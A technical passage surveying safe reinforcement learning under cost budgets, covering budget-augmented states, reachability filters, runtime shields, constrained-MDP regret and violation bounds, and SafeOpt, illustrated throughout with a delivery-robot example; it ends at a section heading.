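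A real learning algorithm needs a finite n. When Sootla and colleagues raised n from 0 to 100 on a simulated double pendulum, fewer runs exceeded the budget. With n at 10,000 and above, runs with unusually high costs appeared again, which the researchers attributed to numerical problems in training.

The method is a wrapper around the simulator, so almost any learning algorithm can use it. On a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, three standard algorithms with the wrapper stayed within budget in every test run, while methods that limit average cost exceeded it in some runs. In a more complex navigation task, a few runs with the wrapper still exceeded the budget.

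Another experiment kept the penalty but removed the remaining budget from the policy's inputs. On the double pendulum, the policy then left much of the budget unspent and did much worse at the task. Because it couldn't adjust to how much budget remained, it had to act as if little was always left. Removing this input made less difference on the swing-up task, because every run began near the same position and costs built up in much the same way.

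A penalty discourages the agent from exceeding its budget, but one can also remove the actions that would lead it to do so. Subtracting past costs from the budget is not enough to identify these actions, because an action that costs nothing now may commit the agent to costs later. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, address this with what they call budget-conditioned reachability. For each state and action, they estimate Q*, the lowest expected cost from that point on, including the cost of the action itself. The agent may take an action only if Q* is no greater than the remaining budget. Q* doesn't depend on the reward, so they can learn it separately and then train the agent to maximise reward among the permitted actions.

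If nothing is random, this works exactly. A deterministic policy provably meets the budget if and only if it takes only permitted actions. The balance is updated by subtraction, with an adjustment for discounting.

The argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot has three hard stops left in its allowance and reaches a fork where one way leads through the market. Even with the most careful driving, it will make one hard stop if the market is quiet and four if it is crowded, and the two are equally likely. The lowest expected number of hard stops is 2.5, which is below the three remaining, so the robot is allowed to enter. If the market is crowded, the robot needs four stops but has only three, so it has no permitted action.

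For random environments, Brahmanage and Kumar replace the exact balance with a "soft" one. After each step, the new balance is the lowest expected cost from the new state plus the slack in the old balance. Without discounting, the slack at the fork is 0.5, so the balance becomes 4.5 in a crowded market and 1.5 in a quiet one, which still averages three. The robot always has a permitted action, and its expected total stays within the original budget.

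However, the soft balance no longer counts hard stops. In the crowded market, the robot's expected number of hard stops may now be 4.5, although it had only three left. That may be fine for an owner who pays a repair bill over many deliveries, since lucky and unlucky trips average out. But the soft balance doesn't protect a drive belt that snaps after a fixed number of hard stops.

The method was tested on 38 benchmark tasks, learning from recorded data without trial and error. Its average cost was within the limit on all 38, and it outperformed every competing method on 16. Results varied widely around these averages. On one navigation task, the mean cost was 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs can't be negative, some results must have been several times the limit.

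A further test used about two years of ship tracks from the Singapore Strait. In congested traffic, the simulated ship came within 555 metres of another vessel in 26% of runs, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached its destination in 88% of runs. Under one of the other methods, the ship came that close in 11% of runs but never reached its destination.

### Turning the balance into a limit on the next step

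The balance can also set a limit for each step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides what is left of the budget by the number of steps left:

τ_t = g · (B − C_t) / (T − t).

B is the budget for a run of T steps, and C_t is the cost incurred before step t. The factor g is at most 1 and gets smaller in dense or fast-changing traffic. If the estimated cost of a proposed action exceeds the threshold τ_t, a shield substitutes a safer action.

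The proof assumes that a substitute with a cost below τ_t always exists, so once the budget is gone, there must always be an action with no cost. The bound on total cost also assumes that the thresholds add up to about B or less, which isn't generally true of this formula. With B = 10, T = 10, g = 1 and no costs along the way, the thresholds rise from 1 to 10 and add up to about 29. The total still stays within B because the threshold is never larger than the remaining budget, so no single step can exceed it.

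The experiments used four driving simulators where traffic changed to varying degrees. Adding the shield to a trained policy cut the average collision rate by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The budget covered closeness to other vehicles and similar hazards, so nothing directly bounded the number of collisions.

Tomashevskiy compared the shield only with the same policy without the shield. A shield with a fixed threshold might have done equally well, so the result is good evidence for shielding but weak evidence for the budget formula. The gain was also uneven. In the merging task with the most traffic change, the rate was 0.025 without the shield and 0.020 with it.

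The table below applies the formula to the robot's whole life and shows how the balance changes when collisions are unevenly spread. Each delivery counts as one step, the budget is ten collisions over 10,000 deliveries, and g is 1.

| Deliveries done | Collisions so far | Balance | Expected collisions permitted on the next delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 0.00022 |
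| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9,000 | 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 9,900 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 9,990 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

If a robot is allowed ten collisions over 10,000 deliveries and has eight in the first 1,000, it has to be about four and a half times safer than planned for the rest. If it has all ten in the first 1,000, it can continue only if it can deliver parcels with no risk at all, so in practice it has to stop with nine-tenths of its work undone. New robots are the most likely to use up their budget early because they know the least. Holding back part of the budget until the robot has learned its routes would help, but the robot would learn more slowly.

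The formula can also allow recklessness late in a deployment. If a robot has hit nobody in 9,990 deliveries, its limit for the next delivery is one expected collision. A reward-maximising policy will take that risk if hurrying earns more reward. The total would still be within the budget of ten collisions, but bystanders never agreed to face more risk because the robot had been safe before. The budget should be a maximum rather than an amount to use up. A simple fix is to cap the threshold, say at 0.001, so that any unused budget expires at the end of the deployment. Past collisions could still lower the threshold, but a safe record couldn't raise it above the cap.

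### Carrying the balance across resets

Both 2026 methods set a budget for a single run. Tomashevskiy's budget covers a finite horizon of T steps. Brahmanage and Kumar's covers one trajectory, whose horizon is also effectively finite because discounting makes costs far enough in the future count for almost nothing. The agent starts with a full budget again at the next reset. The drive belt doesn't recover at the depot, so its remaining budget would have to carry over from one delivery to the next.

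Safety costs would have to be undiscounted. Each update divides a discounted balance by γ, so the balance grows whenever the agent doesn't spend it. With γ = 0.99, a balance that the robot leaves untouched for one delivery of 1,800 steps ends up about 70 million times as large. Sootla and colleagues set the discount factor for safety costs to one in their experiments, which avoids the problem.

The test for permitted actions would also have to account for future deliveries. If even the most careful driving causes 0.0002 expected collisions per delivery, a robot with 9,000 deliveries left has to reserve 1.8 expected collisions for them. If its remaining budget is three, only 1.2 are available for driving faster or trying new routes.

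Carrying the balance over also makes testing harder. A robot carrying the same parcel down the same street may drive differently on delivery 50 and delivery 9,000, so a trial with a full balance is poor evidence of how the robot will drive when the balance has nearly run out. Training also has to cover many starting balances. Sootla and colleagues did this by drawing the initial budget at random between 5 and 100. The resulting policy kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than one trained only on a budget of 60. They don't address violations during training, which would count against a lifetime budget.

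In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) keep a running total of violations for an agent that never gets a reset. Their algorithm divides time into blocks for planning and carries the total from each block into the next. Safe steps reduce the total and unsafe steps raise it. The agent receives a penalty when the total rises above zero, and the penalty per unit of violation grows with the total up to a maximum.

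With high probability, the net violation after T steps grows no faster than about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but a deployment a hundred times longer may have ten times the total violation. In a simulated test of 32,000 steps, the algorithm's violations grew more slowly than the number of steps, while the violations of two competing algorithms grew linearly.

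This has no fixed ceiling, so it is not a lifetime budget. It also has a built-in problem of late recklessness, because an agent with a surplus of 50 can commit 50 units of violation before it incurs any penalty.

The knapsack setting of Brantley and colleagues puts a fixed ceiling on total consumption over all episodes. A learner using their method is likely to consume too much early on because, to encourage exploration, it overestimates the reward of rarely tried actions and underestimates their consumption. In their basic setting, the bound on average excess consumption after k episodes shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so the bound on total excess grows roughly as √k. Under a lifetime ceiling, such a learner would have to plan against less than the full budget to allow for these optimistic estimates.

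Risk needs the same treatment as harm but is easier to lose track of. Suppose that every morning the council limits the chance of a death over the rest of the robot's life to 1%. The robot could plan to take nearly all of that risk today and almost none later, then make the same plan tomorrow if it survived. After 500 days, the chance of at least one death would be over 99%, even though every morning's plan met the limit. To prevent this, the owner has to deduct each day's risk from the remaining allowance, even when nothing went wrong, and can only estimate how much to deduct.

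Someone also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. Brantley and colleagues give the example of a car that runs out of fuel and has to stop. Stopping is harmless for a robot at the depot, but in the middle of a junction it may be the most dangerous thing the robot could do, so the budget has to include enough for the trip back.

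## Learning safely across many episodes

A robot can keep to a risk budget only if it can estimate the risk of a delivery before setting off. A new robot can't do this for streets it has never used, so it has to learn the risks from its own deliveries. The safety limit already applies to those deliveries.

Theorists judge a learning algorithm by two totals over K episodes, one for lost reward and one for excess harm. They call the lost reward regret. If π* is the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the limit b, then

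Regret(K) = (J_r(π*) − J_r(π_1)) + … + (J_r(π*) − J_r(π_K)).

If the best safe policy earns 0.8 per delivery and the robot earns 0.6, its regret grows by 0.2 with each delivery. If the robot never improved, its regret would be proportional to K, the number of deliveries. The usual goal is regret that grows only as √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many deliveries then produce ten times the regret, so the average loss per delivery falls to a tenth.

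The total for harm is the sum of each episode's violation, J_g(π_k) − b. Weak violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, while strong violation counts only the unsafe ones. Regret also has weak and strong versions, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than π*, which makes its regret negative. In the weak version, reckless deliveries can make up for reward that the robot lost by being slow.

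### A price on collisions

Many practical algorithms handle the limit by adding a penalty λ for each unit of safety cost. The agent then maximises J_r(π) − λ · J_g(π), which is an ordinary unconstrained learning problem. After each episode, the algorithm raises λ if the expected cost was above b and lowers it if the cost was below b, but never below zero. Researchers call these methods primal-dual because the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable.

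Suppose the delivery robot can drive fast, for a reward of 1.0 and 0.002 expected collisions, or carefully, for a reward of 0.6 and no collisions. The limit is 0.001 expected collisions. With a penalty of 200 per collision, driving fast and driving carefully are equally good, since 1.0 − 200 × 0.002 = 0.6. The robot drives fast if the penalty is below 200 and carefully if it is above 200. If the penalty starts at 150 and moves by 100 after each delivery, the robot drives fast, the penalty rises to 250, the robot drives carefully, the penalty falls back to 150, and the cycle repeats forever.

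The expected cost alternates between 0 and 0.002, as in the earlier example of cancellation. Over 10,000 deliveries, the weak violation is therefore zero and the strong violation is 5. The average reward is 0.8, the same as the best safe policy's, so the weak regret is also zero.

The best safe policy here tosses a coin before each delivery and drives fast half the time. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* points out that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise like this. The coin-tossing robot has an expected cost of exactly 0.001 on every delivery, so it never breaks the episode-wise limit, although it causes as many collisions on average as the alternating robot. The only difference is that nobody can tell in advance which of its deliveries will be fast. Any limit on expected cost has the awkward feature that this unpredictability can affect whether a policy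 complies.

The penalty-based method can't settle on the coin toss because at a penalty of 200 both ways of driving score equally well, so nothing keeps the robot at the half-and-half mix. Changing the size of the penalty steps doesn't help. In simulations for *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, larger steps made the swings faster but no smaller.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* analysed four algorithms. For the two that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, it proved a √K bound on violation only in the weak sense. For the other two, which use linear programming, the √K bounds hold in the strong sense. Their unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the algorithm can solve for the best policy directly, without adjusting a multiplier. The drawback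 is the size of the calculation. For a robot with 10,000 states, 10 actions and 1,800 steps, the algorithm would have to solve for 180 million unknowns before every delivery.

None of the four is safe from the start. They use optimistic estimates of cost as well as reward, so they treat a little-used street as safer than the data suggest until the robot has tried it.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

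Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, used pessimistic estimates of cost instead of optimistic ones. They assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the limit b by some margin, and that it knows that cost. With probability at least 1 − Δ, every policy the agent then uses meets the limit, and its regret still grows as √K.

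Before each episode, their algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes. Each estimate has an error margin that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits.
2. It adds a multiple of the error margin to each reward, which is optimistic, and to each cost, which is pessimistic.
3. It computes the expected cost of the safe baseline policy from the pessimistic figures. If the result is not yet below the midpoint between the baseline's known cost and b, it runs the baseline again to collect more data.
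4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most b, and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

To see this with two policies, count collisions per thousand deliveries, so that the limit is 1. The baseline takes side streets, has a known rate of 0.4 and earns 0.6. The alternative takes the main road, with a true rate of 0.8 and a true reward of 0.8, but the robot knows neither figure. The robot can also mix the two by taking the main road with probability p. The largest p it may use satisfies

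(1 − p) · (pessimistic rate, side streets) + p · (pessimistic rate, main road) = 1.

| Stage | Pessimistic rate, side streets | Pessimistic rate, main road | Largest permitted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deliveries | 1.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Baseline confirmed | 0.65 | 20 | 1.8% |
| Some main-road trips | 0.5 | 3 | 20% |
| Many main-road trips | 0.45 | 1.1 | 85% |
| Main road confirmed | 0.45 | 0.95 | 100% |

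In the first row, even the baseline looks unsafe on the pessimistic figures, so the robot must rely on what it was told and keep to side streets. It may start exploring once the baseline's pessimistic rate falls below 0.7, the midpoint between 0.4 and 1. In the second row, the robot may take the main road on 1.8% of deliveries. Even if the main road actually caused 20 collisions per thousand, this mix of routes would average at most 1 per thousand.

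The robot uses this permission because it is optimistic about reward. It has no data on main-road rewards, so it assumes they are high and takes the main road as often as it is allowed. If the trips go badly and its optimistic estimate of the reward falls below what the baseline earns, it goes back to side streets. The robot would never have tried the main road if it had been pessimistic about reward, and it would have taken that road every time from the first day if it had also been optimistic about safety.

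If the main road's true rate were 1.3, the pessimistic rate would stay above 1.3, and p would never exceed two-thirds. A p of two-thirds also gives the best safe mix, since one-third of 0.4 plus two-thirds of 1.3 is 1.

Exploration depends entirely on the baseline's margin. If the baseline's rate were exactly 1, p would stay at zero forever. In Liu and colleagues' bounds, halving the margin doubles the leading term of the regret and, when the margin is small, roughly quadruples the number of episodes run with the baseline. The bounds are too large to use for planning. For a robot with 100 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 10^26 baseline episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, though the true number could be much smaller.

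Learning is slow when harm is rare, even under much more favourable assumptions. After n trips without a collision, the upper end of a simple 95% interval for the collision rate is about 3/n. Suppose the engineers know the baseline's rate exactly and have already made 150 test trips on the main road without a collision, which gives the starting figure of 20 per thousand. Even if the robot never has a collision there, it would need about 13,000 deliveries before it could take the main road every time, and it is retired after 10,000. A fleet that shared its data would learn sooner. The robot could also learn faster by counting near misses, but the guarantee would then apply to near misses rather than collisions.

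A more serious problem with the mixing is that the limit applies to a delivery before the robot has chosen a route. People on the main road meet the robot after that choice, when its collision rate, given what it knows by then, is 20 times the limit. The many deliveries on side streets bring the average down, but they don't make the main road safer. Gan and Mandal's constraint, which limits expected cost from every point the robot can reach, would rule this out.

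### Without a known safe policy

Sometimes engineers know that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the limit it stays, but not the policy itself. Liu and colleagues then use a penalty-based method with a tightened limit, b − ε_k, where ε_k shrinks as roughly 1/√k. The total tightening over K episodes grows as √K, as does the total error from estimating the environment. The tightening therefore offsets the error and keeps the total violation below a constant no matter how long the agent runs.

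In the weak kind of violation, the algorithm breaks the limit in early episodes and makes up for it with extra caution in later ones.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* gave the first proof that an efficient primal-dual method can control strong violation, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* had left as an open question. The method adds one term that rewards the policy for staying random and another that penalises large Lagrange multipliers. In the fast-or-careful example, the first term breaks the tie at a multiplier of 200 in favour of the half-and-half mix, which the plain method couldn't hold. With both terms, the policy swings less and less until it settles.

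Strong regret and strong violation over K episodes both grow at most as K^0.93. The number of episodes that exceed the limit by ε or more is then at most about K^0.93/ε, so their share of all episodes shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. Leaving out constants, K^0.93/K is 0.52 after 10,000 episodes and takes about 2 × 10^14 episodes to reach 0.1. For ε = 0.001 and a robot that makes 10,000 deliveries, the bound is greater than 10,000, so it allows every delivery to exceed the limit by that much.

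The method did better in simulations than in theory. The simulations used a small random environment with five states, five actions and five steps, and an objective that conflicted with the constraint. The plain primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the run, while the new version settled on a safe policy. The plain version still scored better on weak regret, so judging by that measure alone would have favored the unsafe algorithm. The good results came from hand-tuned settings, but with the settings from the proof, the advantage took many episodes to appear.

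*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines the stabilising terms with a shrinking safety margin in an algorithm called FlexDOME. Because strong violation doesn't let a cautious episode offset an unsafe one, it isn't enough for the total caution to cover the total error. FlexDOME's margin therefore shrinks no faster than the errors do from one episode to the next, and the strong violation grows at most logarithmically.

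In return, FlexDOME gives up reward. Its strong regret grows as K^(5/6), which at 10,000 episodes is about 2,150, compared with 100 for √K, again ignoring constants. It also needs to know the size of the unknown safe policy's margin. And a nearly constant total violation can still be large, because it only means that unsafe episodes become rare or mild after a learning period, which could last several thousand of the robot's deliveries.

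Violation follows a similar pattern when limits apply to single steps. With the step-wise method of Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, violation grows as √K in the general case. They also prove a bound that grows only as a power of log K, but it depends on how clearly the problem separates good choices from bad ones.

A designer can also allow violations during learning and require only the final policy to be safe. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that learning takes about as many episodes as it would without constraints if the final policy may violate them slightly. If no violation is allowed, the number of episodes rises by a factor of (H/ζ)², where H is the number of steps in an episode and ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. For an episode of 1,800 steps and a margin of 0.0006 collisions, that factor is nine trillion.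 A designer who can tolerate a final policy slightly over the limit, or can set the limit slightly lower than necessary, may therefore need far fewer episodes.

### When there are too many states to list

The methods so far keep separate estimates for each state and action, but a delivery robot is almost never in exactly the same state twice. Kitamura and colleagues instead describe each state and action with d numbers, called features, such as speed or the distance to the nearest person. They assume that the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of these features. The robot then has to learn the weights, and what it learns on one street carries over to others.

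With high probability, the algorithm meets the limit in every episode and has regret of order √K over K episodes. It was the first to do both in this setting. An earlier method's violations grew as √K, and its computing time grew as K^H for episodes of H steps, which is impractical when episodes are long. The new algorithm's computing time depends on the number of features and steps, but not on the number of states.

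The algorithm balances optimism and pessimism with a single weight on safety. If even the highest weight doesn't produce a policy that looks safe under pessimistic estimates, the robot uses the baseline. If the lowest weight produces such a policy, the robot uses that policy. Otherwise, the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of weights to find the smallest one that produces a policy that looks safe. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the robot falls back on the baseline only about log K times, so the baseline's low reward has little effect in the long run. In their experiments, the algorithm had no violations, while the earlier method did.

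The proof requires engineers to supply the right features and the reward and cost of each action, so that only the transitions are unknown. It also requires a single safety limit and the same starting state in every episode. Starting at a depot fixes the location, but loads and addresses still differ. One could treat each new order as a random first step if orders came from a fixed distribution, but the proof doesn't cover starting conditions that an adversary chooses.

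*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives a comparable guarantee for systems whose next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus noise. Its algorithm, SOOPER, satisfies the constraint throughout learning with probability 1 − Δ, and its average regret goes to zero. Instead of linear features, it requires a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose uncertainty estimates cover its errors.

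The main results compare as follows, with logarithmic factors and constants left out:

| Method | What the agent must know about safe policies | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, linear programming | One exists | √K, strong | √K, strong |
| *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, price-based | One exists with a margin | √K, weak | √K, weak |
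| Liu and colleagues, with baseline | One such policy and its cost | Zero in every episode | √K |
| Liu and colleagues, without baseline | The size of the margin | Constant, weak | √K |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | The size of the margin | K^0.93, strong | K^0.93, strong |
| Kitamura and colleagues | One such policy and its margin | Zero in every episode | √K |
| Zuo, Wang and He | The size of the margin | Nearly constant, strong | K^(5/6), strong |

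### What the proofs take for granted

Every method in the table relies on resets between episodes. Guarantees without resets exist but are weaker. For example, *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves bounds of order T^(2/3) on both regret and constraint violation over T steps. Resets matter especially for an agent that learns about collisions by colliding, because it must still work afterwards.

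The agent must also observe the costs. The observations may be noisy, but they have to be right on average. If the robot's sensors miss half of its collisions, the algorithm will learn a collision rate half as high as the true one. It could then run policies with twice the permitted collision rate while its records showed no violation.

Finally, the environment has to stay the same. The estimates give a delivery from last year as much weight as one from yesterday, and the error margins only shrink. If the brakes wear, the robot will rely on outdated estimates with error margins that are too small.

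### Is the safety assumed in advance?

The zero-violation results depend on someone giving the agent a safe policy, which a sceptic could call circular. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this dependence in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which extends zero violation to agents with several competing objectives. They observe that the existence of a safe policy doesn't protect an agent that doesn't know which policy is safe. If the agent knows the policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still have no violations. If it knows neither, they can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant.

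An agent needs some prior knowledge, because without it the agent can't tell whether its first action is safe. On the first delivery, all the safety comes from the baseline policy. The algorithm then learns, without breaking the limit, which other policies are safe. In the two-route example, the engineers vouched only for the side streets, and the robot learned to take the main road.

The assumption of a safe baseline is easy to satisfy when doing nothing is harmless. The delivery robot can stay in the depot, a baseline that needs no testing because the robot can't hit anyone there, though it also earns nothing. With a pessimistic main-road rate of 20 per thousand, the robot could then go out on 5% of orders and refuse the rest while it learned. The assumption is much harder to satisfy in automated anaesthesia, where stopping halfway is not safe. Zuo, Wang and He give anaesthesia as an example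 of a task where a few severe errors can do irreversible harm.

For driving, Li, Shu and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits as the baseline. This is reasonable, but the controller's collision rate can't be read off its rules. To show with 95% confidence that it has at most 0.4 collisions per thousand deliveries, the engineers would need about 7,500 deliveries without a collision, three-quarters of the robot's working life. The theorems assume that this limit holds, so their failure probability Δ doesn't include the chance that the baseline is less safe than the engineers believe. The 7,500 deliveries would also cover only particular loads on particular streets, and the robot will need a safe baseline for the others too.

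## From tested settings to untested ones by continuity

Testing against a limit on fatal crashes requires hundreds of times as many clean deliveries as the 7,500 for the cautious controller, and no trial can include every load, street and kind of weather. If safety changes gradually from one setting to the next, the engineers can extend a result to settings they haven't tried, but they still need enough test deliveries to measure rare harm.

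### Clean tests on their own

As before, a robot with an independent crash risk of p per delivery completes n deliveries without a crash with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that a clean trial leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty sets of n trials would have no failures.

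The council's limit of 1% over 10,000 deliveries requires a p of about one in a million, so n has to be about 3 million, which would take 300 robots their entire working lives. A single crash during the trial would raise n to about 4.7 million. If a prototype completes all 10,000 of its deliveries without a crash, that shows only that p is at most 0.0003, and at that rate the next robot would have a 95% chance of crashing in its working life.

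The test deliveries also have to be made under the conditions the robot will face in use. Suppose it rains on a tenth of the robot's deliveries, and the engineers test only in dry weather. Even after three million test deliveries without a crash, the robot could still crash on one in a thousand deliveries in the rain. The average crash rate over all weather would then be one in ten thousand, a hundred times the target.

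Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers don't usually demonstrate rigorously that the most critical software meets its numerical target. In 2011, they recalled that requirements for fewer than 10^-9 failures per hour had prompted the paper. By the same formula, a trial without failures for such a target would last 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, concluded that statistical methods can't feasibly establish reliability at this level, even for software designed to tolerate faults.

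### The continuity step

Let z be a setting that the engineers choose, such as the robot's top speed, and let J(z) be the expected safety cost of a delivery at that setting. Suppose tests show that J(z) is at most u. If J changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for any other setting z′

J(z′) ≤ J(z) + L · d(z, z′) ≤ u + L · d(z, z′).

The setting z′ therefore meets the limit b if its distance from z is at most (b − u)/L.

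To use this, the engineers need a cost they can measure in a reasonable number of deliveries. Let the safety cost be 1 for each second the robot moves within half a metre of a person, and let the limit be b = 20 seconds per delivery. At a top speed of 8 km/h, tests show that the expected cost is at most u = 14. If L is 2 seconds per km/h, every speed within (20 − 14)/2 = 3 km/h of the tested one meets the limit, so the engineers can certify speeds up to 11 km/h without testing them.

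Extending the bound to untested speeds doesn't reduce confidence in it. If the engineers are 95% sure of u and L is correct, they are at least 95% sure that the bounds hold at every speed up to 11 km/h, because none of these bounds can fail unless u does. If they test several speeds, they can use whichever test gives the lowest bound at a given speed, provided that the confidence level covers all the tests together.

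But the engineers can't repeat the step without new tests. The bound on the cost at 11 km/h is already at the limit of 20, so before going faster they have to run the robot at 11 km/h and find out whether its actual cost is lower.

The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of settings. If each test covers 3 units on either side, a setting with a range of 30 units takes five tests. Two such settings take 25 tests and five such settings take 3,125, if the distance between two combinations is the largest difference in any one setting.

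For rare harm, the more serious limitation is that u + L · d is never smaller than u. If the limit is on the probability of a fatal crash, n deliveries at one speed without such a crash give a u of about 3/n. The engineers would need more than 3 million crash-free deliveries at that speed before they could extend a one-in-a-million limit to any other speed. Continuity reduces the number of settings they have to test, but not the number of deliveries each tested setting needs. In practice they have to limit something more frequent, such as close passes, and argue separately that fewer close passes mean fewer deaths.

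### SafeOpt: working outwards from a safe start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned the continuity step into SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting while testing only settings it has already certified. The original SafeOpt keeps a single measure of performance above a minimum, for example to avoid painful treatments while looking for a helpful one. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to safety limits that are separate from performance, because a robot controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot dangerously. The delivery robot needs the extended version because its reward and its close passes are different quantities.

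With the limit written as a cap on cost, the algorithm works like this:

1. It starts from a seed set, one or more settings that the engineers already know to be safe.
2. It fits one Gaussian process to the reward and one to the safety cost, using all tests so far. At every setting, each process gives an interval μ ± α · σ. The algorithm keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so the bounds never loosen.
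3. It certifies every setting z′ for which some certified setting z satisfies u(z) + L · d(z, z′) ≤ b, where u(z) is now the upper end of the cost interval at z.
4. It picks out two kinds of candidate among the certified settings. A potential maximiser could still have the highest reward, given its interval. An expander could still lead to new certified settings, if its true cost turned out to be at the lower end of its interval.
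5. It tests the candidate with the widest interval and returns to step 2.
6. It can stop once no candidate's interval is wider than a chosen ε. It then recommends the certified setting with the highest guaranteed reward.

In the robot example, the candidate top speeds are the whole numbers from 4 to 15 km/h, b is 20 and L is 2. Faster deliveries earn more, and the engineers know by how much, so only the cost is uncertain. Each test is a batch of 100 deliveries. If the cost of a single delivery has a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the batch average has a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and with α = 4 the interval is about ±2 seconds. The seed set contains only 6 km/h.

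| Speed tested | Average cost | Interval | Reach, (20 − u)/2 | Fastest certified speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 11 | 9 to 13 | 3.5 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 9 km/h | 14 | 12 to 16 | 2 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 11 km/h, 16 batches | 18.4 | 17.9 to 18.9 | 0.55 km/h | 11 km/h |

After the batch at 6 km/h, the cost at 9 km/h can be at most 13 + 3 × 2 = 19, so the algorithm certifies speeds up to 9 km/h. It tests 9 km/h next because that is the certified speed furthest from the data and so has the widest interval. It then uses the result to certify 10 and 11 km/h in the second expansion.

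Testing at 11 km/h does not produce a third expansion. After the first batch there, the lower end of the cost interval is 16.4. A cost that low would certify 12 km/h, so the algorithm keeps testing. It also returns to some of the slower speeds, whose costs might still be low enough to certify 12. With ε = 1, it needs about 1,600 deliveries at a speed to narrow the interval enough to stop testing there, or fewer if it can infer something from neighbouring speeds. The two expansions took 200 deliveries, but confirming that there is nothing more to gain could take most of the robot's working life. The engineers can stop early, since the safety guarantee covers every test up to then. They lose only the assurance that they have found the best speed.

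Suppose the true cost is 18.4 at 11 km/h and 19.6 at 12 km/h. The faster speed is safe, but even if the algorithm knew the cost at 11 km/h exactly, its bound at 12 would be 20.4, so it can never certify that speed as safe. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting reachable from the seed set, not the best safe setting overall. The algorithm also can't cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one. If the robot shook badly at 12 and 13 km/h but ran smoothly at 14, the search would never reach 14.

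The selection rule has to balance seeking high reward against expanding the certified region. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the certified setting with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. In some runs the simpler method got stuck at a local optimum because it never tested the low-reward settings at the edge of the certified region. Testing those would have expanded the region to include a better optimum.

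### What SafeOpt guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tests is safe and, after enough tests, its recommendation is within ε of the best reachable setting. Their bound on the number of tests grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the bound. The proof relies on three assumptions that are open to doubt: the seed set is non-empty and safe, L is correct, and the function is regular enough for the Gaussian process to model.

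The theorem limits the expected cost of each delivery, not the lifetime total. To halve the permitted total, the engineers would have to run the search with b = 10. With the figures in the table, even the seed speed would then exceed the limit.

The proof also requires much wider intervals than one would want to use. In Sui and colleagues' formula, α² contains the term 300 · γ · ln³(t/δ), where γ measures how much t tests could reveal about the function. With γ = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 10, α is about 210. The interval of ±2 in the example would become ±105, and the robot would never leave 6 km/h. Berkenkamp and colleagues' formula gives an α of about 10 for the same γ and δ, if the noise level and the bound on the function's size are both 1. The first expansion would then stop at 8 km/h. Their example run uses an interval of only two standard deviations on each side, which is too narrow for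 the theorem to apply.

SafeOpt nevertheless did well with practical settings. Sui and colleagues first ran it on 100 random functions drawn from the same Gaussian process that the algorithm assumed, with 100 safe starting points for each. Under these ideal conditions, it was very unlikely to test anything unsafe. They then ran it on real film ratings, counting a recommendation as unsafe if the user disliked the film. SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations, while a standard search without safety limits made them often. On recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings. However, the researchers had fitted the kernel for that experiment to data from 351 stimulations, and the makers of a new robot would have no such data.

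### Other ways to build the interval

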